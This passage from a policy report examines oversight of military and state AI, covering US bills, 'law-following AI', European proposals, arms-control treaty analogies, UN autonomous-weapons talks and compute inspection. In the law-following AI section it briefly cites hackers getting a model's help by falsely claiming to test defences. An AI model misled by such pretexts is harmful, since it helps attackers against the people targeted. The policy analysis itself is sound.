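The more immediate difficulty is getting the plan enacted. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), Democrats won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats in November, which gives them control of both chambers from January. They would need 290 and 67 to override a presidential veto. But the law firm expects the new majorities to use hearings and subpoenas to find out how the military plans with AI and what limits apply. Hearings and subpoenas don't need the president's signature, so they may add more to oversight over the next two years than any bill.

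### Senator Slotkin's bill

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, took a simpler approach in the AI Guardrails Act of 2026, written in response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* lists three bans: the government could not use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, let it use lethal force without human input, or let it launch or detonate a nuclear weapon on its own. The Pentagon replied that its existing rules already forbid the first two. Slotkin argues that a statute would have made Anthropic's contract terms unnecessary, and the defence secretary could not rewrite it, as is possible with a directive.

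The bill would restrict the state in areas where private people mostly need no special rule, since they don't have nuclear weapons. But it relies on existing overseers to notice a breach. An inspector general could investigate and report classified surveillance but not end it, and people who suspected that the Pentagon was watching them would face the same obstacle as the plaintiffs in *Clapper*. The bill would help most inside the Pentagon, where a lawyer could cite the statute before a project began. Its effect on contractors would depend on how it was drafted. If a company used AI to analyse Americans' location records and sold the Pentagon only the conclusions, the Pentagon might argue that it had not itself used AI for surveillance.

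Congress has not passed the bill and shows no sign of voting on it. Slotkin, who sits on the Armed Services Committee, hoped it would influence the annual defence bill instead, and to some extent it may have. The Senate committee's version includes rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, and Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A Democrat and a Republican also want the Pentagon to study whether soldiers who rely on AI lose essential skills.

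The House committee's version does less, mostly directing the Pentagon to consider these issues when it updates its own directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* therefore called the Senate rules' path to final passage uncertain. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include robust limits. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

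### AI that refuses illegal orders

Another proposal is to build a check into the AI itself, through "law-following AI" agents designed to refuse illegal orders, and to refuse illegal methods even when the goal is lawful. O'Keefe and others set out the idea in a 2025 paper, which O'Keefe also discussed with Frazier, DiResta and colleagues in *Cullen O’Keefe on the Impending Wave of AI Agents* (2025). Governments could require this design for AI in sensitive public roles, so that a model replacing a police analyst would also take on the analyst's duty to refuse illegal orders.

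Only this proposal places a check at every classified use. The check can also take effect immediately, whereas courts and auditors have to wait for a complaint or a file to review. It would work for contractors as well as agencies if the contract required the same model.

A law-following model can't always tell what is legal. It sees only the facts its user provides, and a user can easily invent an innocent story, as the Chinese hackers did when they told Claude that they were testing defences. The law itself may also be in dispute, as it was over the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. In that case, a law-following model would have had to either accept the surveillance court's secret rulings and help with an illegal programme, or reject them and overrule a court. More than 40 scholars met in Cambridge in August 2025 to work on such questions, including how well machines can reason about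 law and whether automated compliance could lead to "perfect enforcement", in which every breach of every rule is punished.

O'Keefe himself thinks the design is not enough, because a clever model can obey every law and still find gaps in the law. For example, buying location data instead of seeking a warrant may be legal, and a law-following AI would then have no reason to refuse. He proposes congressional approval partly to address conduct that no rule anticipated.

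The government may also resist. In the Anthropic case, the D.C. Circuit counted a model's refusals as evidence of a supply chain risk. The June memorandum calls for AI that is "steerable", but also for AI that operates in accordance with the law, so a model that openly refused illegal orders could satisfy it if the government had tested and accepted that design. Even then, an agency that controls the model may be able to retrain it to remove the refusals.

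### The Slovenian recommendations

In Europe, it is up to each country to fill much of the gap left by the AI Act's national security exemption. The Slovenian group Danes je nov dan has recommended ways for its government to do this. *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), published by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, sets out four measures.

The government would define national security narrowly for AI, so that police could not avoid the AI Act by calling surveillance of a protest a security matter. It would set stricter rules than the Act does for police and migration AI, including face recognition. National law would specify who may authorise searches of recorded footage and what happens after a refusal. Every public-sector AI system, including those for national security, would be listed in a public register, and there would be a way to suspend a system immediately if it violated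 fundamental rights.

The narrow definition may be the most useful of the four, because it could settle, before a dispute begins, whether any overseer has authority. A public register would be harder to get accepted, because an intelligence service could reasonably object that listing a tool tells its targets how to avoid it. A workable version might publish the type of system and its legal basis, and give the details to a security-cleared committee such as the Dutch CTIVD. The group asks for an "internal" system of monitoring and suspension, which leaves open whether anyone outside the government would have the power to switch off an AI system. Its published summary does not mention contractors.

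| Proposal or model | Sees classified uses? | Understands the AI? | Can stop a use? | Reaches contractors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch approval and inspection | Yes | Partly, with technical staff | Yes, though not at every stage | Through the service that hires them |
| Approval by Congress | Yes, with cleared staff | Yes, if the new office is funded | Yes, before use; later by changing the law | Yes, with penalties for suppliers |
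| Slotkin's bill | Only through existing overseers | No new expertise | The law forbids it, but somebody has to enforce it | Unclear |
| Law-following AI | Present at every use | Not the same as understanding the facts | Yes, by refusing | If contracts require it |
| Slovenian recommendations | A public register, if services comply | No new expertise | Yes, from inside government | Not specified |

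The safeguards in the plan for Congress are strongest before a system starts work. After that, the plan depends on the reports Congress demands and on the same inspectors general whom a president can dismiss. A Dutch-style inspector with the power to halt an operation would strengthen oversight at that stage, and Congress could approve a system only on condition that such an inspector has access to it. None of this would help people abroad much. O'Keefe's suggested list covers domestic uses, Slotkin's surveillance ban protects Americans, and a foreigner targeted for attack by an American system would still rely mainly on the Pentagon's own review and the law of war.

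## Can a ban bind states as well?

Domestic oversight gives little protection to people abroad. A government that wants to restrain foreign armies and intelligence services has to reach an agreement with the states that control them. There is no world police force to enforce a treaty, so its effect depends on how well the other members can detect violations and what they are willing to do about them.

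The three main treaties on weapons of mass destruction all leave states some freedom, but they differ in how much.

| Treaty | Whom it binds | What it leaves open | How members check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | All members equally; each must also bind private people | Peaceful and protective uses; chemicals for law enforcement | International inspectors |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | All members equally; each must also bind private people | Peaceful and protective work | No inspectors; annual reports that many members don't file |
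| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Most members fully, five nuclear states only partly | The five keep their weapons while they negotiate disarmament | Inspectors in non-nuclear states; the five choose what to open |

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds states first. Each of its 193 members has promised never to make, keep or use chemical weapons, and must then make these acts a crime for everyone on its territory and for its nationals abroad. With many AI laws, legislators instead start with private people and then decide how far to include the state.

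Prosecutors used the American version of this criminal law against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread toxic chemicals on the car door and letter box of a woman pregnant by Bond's husband. In 2014, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a local crime. The law exempts federal agencies that hold chemical weapons, but only until they destroy them.

Many poisons have ordinary uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon by its purpose. It allows a waterworks to store chlorine but bans anyone from putting it in a bomb. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check military sites and chemical plants, including privately owned plants. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. A member can also demand a surprise inspection of another member,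 but none has done so.

Inspection has not stopped all cheating. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators concluded that its air force attacked people with sarin and chlorine in later years. The other members imposed only a mild penalty, suspending Syria's voting rights in 2021.

### The law enforcement exception

The convention lets states use toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control" but forbids riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare. Police may therefore use a gas that soldiers may not use in battle. The EU AI Act, by contrast, restricts the police and exempts the army.

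Members have long disagreed about the word "including". On the broad reading, riot control is only one example, and the police may use other chemicals. The drafting history gives this reading some support, because some countries that execute prisoners by lethal injection wanted to keep doing so. On the narrow reading, the police may use only agents like tear gas, whose effects soon wear off.

The dispute became urgent in October 2002, when Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol to knock everyone out before storming the building. About 130 hostages died, nearly all from the gas. Russia said the gas was based on fentanyl, and British scientists later found two related drugs in samples from survivors. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2011 that the decision to use the gas did not violate the right to life, but that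 the poor planning of the rescue did.

In 2021, the convention's members voted 85 to 10 that using such drugs as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement. Russia and China voted against this interpretation and can still dispute it.

Critics of the broad reading fear that a government would learn from a police programme how to make and spread a gas that its army could then use. An AI treaty could have the same weakness. If it banned autonomous weapons in war but allowed armed police robots, a government could develop targeting software for its police and keep it ready for its soldiers.

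### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful" justification. A laboratory may keep live anthrax to test a vaccine, and no inspector checks what else it does. A member state that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom can each veto action against themselves.

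The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the convention, ratified it in 1975 and expanded its weapons programme at the same time. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially developed vaccines and other medicines. By some estimates, the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak. The exception for peaceful research gave these institutes a cover story, because a plant that grows bacteria for a vaccine needs much the same equipment as one that grows them for a bomb.

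In spring 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. A team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

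Outsiders learned the size of the programme mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and British and American experts visited several sites in 1991. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, later said that many of his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, but he saw no sign of a weapons programme when he toured US sites in December 1991. Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive work in 1992, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

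Defensive research can also alarm other governments. In 2001, the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to study the threat. US officials called the work defensive, but some arms control experts thought it broke the Biological Weapons Convention, because the clause on delivery devices has no explicit exception for protective research.

Negotiators spent more than six years on an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. US officials argued that inspections would expose biodefence and commercial secrets and still miss cheats. The Soviet case partly supports them, since a visitor can easily mistake a weapons plant for a vaccine factory. But inspectors with a right of entry could have questioned staff and taken samples at Sverdlovsk within weeks, so other countries would not have had to wait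 13 years for an admission.

Research groups from the United States, China, Russia, India and elsewhere have suggested a smaller step. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) asks governments to consider a mechanism for giving the convention's members scientific advice on AI and biological weapons, and to explore new international agreements on the most dangerous risks. Advisers could tell members what to look for, but they could not inspect laboratories. They would also need money and authority. Chan and colleagues note that international committees on the misuse of biotechnology have often lacked both.

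### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons because they exploded one before 1967. They are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members give up such weapons and accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they can get help with civil nuclear power, and the five promise to negotiate "in good faith" on disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for these negotiations and no penalty if they fail.

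The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear weapons for all but five of its members, and that ban has worked better than many people expected. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. Besides the five exempt states, they are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

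Disarmament has gone less well. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. Brussels Signal's *States increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power* (2026) reports an estimated 12,187 in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles. Much of this fall of more than 80 per cent came from the end of the Cold War and from agreements between Washington and Moscow. The total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, expects new warheads to outpace the dismantling soon. China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026.

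The treaty's members meet about every five years to review the bargain. In May 2026, they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned US and Israeli attacks on its internationally inspected nuclear facilities. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Iran conflict the primary cause of the failure.

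Even if the 2026 NPT review conference had succeeded, it would have achieved little disarmament. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes how the five nuclear states, which agreed on almost nothing else, worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The last version called for "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions". The next review conference is in 2031.

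The other members accepted a duty that inspectors check in exchange for a promise that they cannot enforce. Most have stayed in the treaty because they do not want their neighbours to have nuclear weapons either. But a country that had to give up advanced AI while a few others kept it could reasonably demand a deadline and a penalty before signing.

### Autonomous weapons at the UN

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and decides by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026.

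The convention's review conference in Geneva that November was the main chance to meet this deadline. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

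The proposal became weaker over the week, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty. By the early hours of Saturday, 21 November, the protocol had become "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases were dropped. At 4:30 a.m., the conference announced that a group of experts would "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Members will decide later whether it should be binding.

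Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. The United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, according to EU diplomats, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". That description is fair only if the alternative was no agreement.

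The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules that keep people in control of the use of force. Its legal adviser, Georgia Hinds, told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions is not a problem "that you can fix with better technology". The ICRC would object even to a weapon that never missed, whereas better models could remove Anthropic's objection to lethal autonomous warfare.

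The delay matters because the technology is already in use, though people disagree about how widely. SIPRI (2026) lists autonomous weapons and AI-assisted targeting among the tools that armies now use routinely. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike on their own have appeared only in select instances. The difference may come partly from definitions, since only some of them count a drone as autonomous if it steers itself for the last few seconds after a person has picked the target.

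A state can also support a ban but define the weapon so narrowly that its own systems are not covered. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) criticises an influential definition that covers only systems able to expand their own abilities beyond human expectations. Probably no weapon now in service meets that definition. The paper proposes stricter oversight for any weapon that needs machine learning to work and uses it to help decide on lethal force, even if a person gives the final order.

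Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI rules, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can buy or build some autonomous weapons. A treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would require every member to outlaw this domestically. Without a treaty, each country decides for itself.

The states that want binding rules could write a treaty elsewhere, where no single country has a veto, as others did with landmines in 1997. But such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and Russia and the United States probably would not join.

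### UN bodies that leave out military AI

The UN's main new bodies on AI have no mandate over military AI. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to the "non-military domain". The Council of Europe's AI convention also leaves out national defence. Governments agree more easily on civil AI if they don't have to discuss their weapons, but the panel can't advise them on using AI to select targets.

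Countries negotiate military AI separately, with weaker results. In late 2025, a UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, and another on AI in nuclear command by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia opposed both resolutions, which are not binding. Options at the 2026 Geneva talks ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge, and the Arms Control Association (2026) reports no consensus.

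The Netherlands began a third series of meetings, on responsible military AI, open to companies and researchers as well as governments. The US and China declined to sign the meetings' 2026 declaration. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described the difficulty as a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. Two rivals may both be safer if neither builds a weapon, but each fears being the only one without it.

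### A draft treaty for states and companies alike

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, believes that superintelligence, which it defines as AI that far surpasses people at almost all intellectual work, could kill everyone. In November 2025, it published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

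The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, a hundredth of the level at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need monitoring. Owners would have to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, and inspectors would check what the chips were doing. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide.

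These limits would apply to a defence ministry's laboratory as well as to a company. MIRI argues that a superintelligence nobody can control would be equally dangerous whoever built it, so exempting trustworthy governments would make no sense. This reasoning doesn't apply to face recognition or propaganda, where the harm depends heavily on the user. The draft would also let people keep using today's AI, so police could still use it to watch protesters.

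A fixed limit on computing also becomes weaker as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, then after three years a run at the limit would produce a model that once required 27 times as much computing. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research as well, which is much harder to inspect than a building full of chips. It also accepts that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

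### Denial for some, deterrence for others

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats states and private people differently. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who headed the AI company Scale AI at the time.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that governments stop terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking advanced AI chips, protecting model weights from theft and requiring safeguards on publicly available models, much as they guard uranium. Rival states already have chips and experts, so the proposal relies on threats to restrain them. If one country tried to gain a decisive lead through superintelligence, others could sabotage its project, starting with covert cyberattacks and perhaps ending with air strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation "Mutual Assured AI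 Malfunction" and think it already exists to some degree, because data centres are easy to attack.

This approach doesn't need trust or a signed treaty, which is its main advantage over MIRI's. But deterrence works only if each side can see what the other is doing and knows which step will provoke an attack. A rival might mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance, or miss a real bid hidden in a bunker. Nuclear retaliation follows a visible act, such as a missile launch, but sabotage would have to come before anyone knew what the finished model could do.

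The strategy also gives little protection to a country's own people. A rival might bomb a data centre to avoid being dominated, but it has no similar reason to stop a government from using an existing model to choose which of its citizens to detain.

### What could inspectors see?

Training a large model is hard to hide from a determined inspector. An H100 processor might perform about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second during training. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days would need about 32,000 of these processors, drawing roughly 45 megawatts with cooling, enough for tens of thousands of homes. Satellites can detect buildings and cooling equipment on that scale, and electricity companies have records of power use. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could also count the chips where they are made.

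The same arithmetic explains MIRI's low registration threshold. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so a single unregistered cluster could hardly break the limit. A government might still divide a run among many hidden sites or build chips in secret. Inspectors would need whistleblowers and intelligence services as well as meters to catch either.

Inspectors would find it much harder to check how a government uses a finished model. A copy fits on a few storage drives, and many models run on a single server. The server draws about the same power whether it answers tax questions or ranks dissidents for arrest. Logs could reveal the difference, but the agency under inspection would control them. A weapon's use can be just as hard to check. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that some attack drones can switch between human approval and AI control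 during a mission, so an inspector who examined one on the ground could not tell how soldiers would use it.

Another reason biological AI is hard to inspect is that much of it is already public. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading biological AI tools, in which 61.5 per cent of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Inspectors can't count copies that anyone can download. They could still inspect the laboratories and DNA suppliers that a weapons programme needs, which is one argument for adding inspectors to the Biological Weapons Convention.

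### Is an imperfectly checked ban worth having?

A ban can deter cheating even if some violations go undetected. Suppose a government gains *g* if it cheats undetected and loses *L* if the other members catch it, which happens with probability *p*. Cheating has a negative expected value if *p* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *L*). If the loss from being caught is four times the gain from cheating, inspectors need to detect more than one violation in five.

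Norms can raise *L*, because a government that has signed a ban loses more reputation if it is caught breaking it. They can also raise *p* by giving insiders a reason to report violations. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme from foreigners and from most of its own officials, and defectors still exposed it. No government today openly claims a right to biological weapons, even though nobody inspects for them.

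The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines also changed the behaviour of some countries that never joined. The legal trade in these mines almost stopped, and the United States, which is not a member, has hardly used them since the 1991 Gulf War. This happened even though the treaty has no permanent inspectors and Russia and China never joined either. The norm has been weakest where governments feel most threatened. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

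An AI ban might fail for the same reason. If a government believed that superintelligence would make it too powerful to punish, *L* would have little effect on its decision, and inspectors would have to catch it before it finished the work. For domestic surveillance, *L* may be small because other governments lose little when a state spies on its own citizens. The surveilling government may face nothing worse than a critical report or a ruling from a human rights court.
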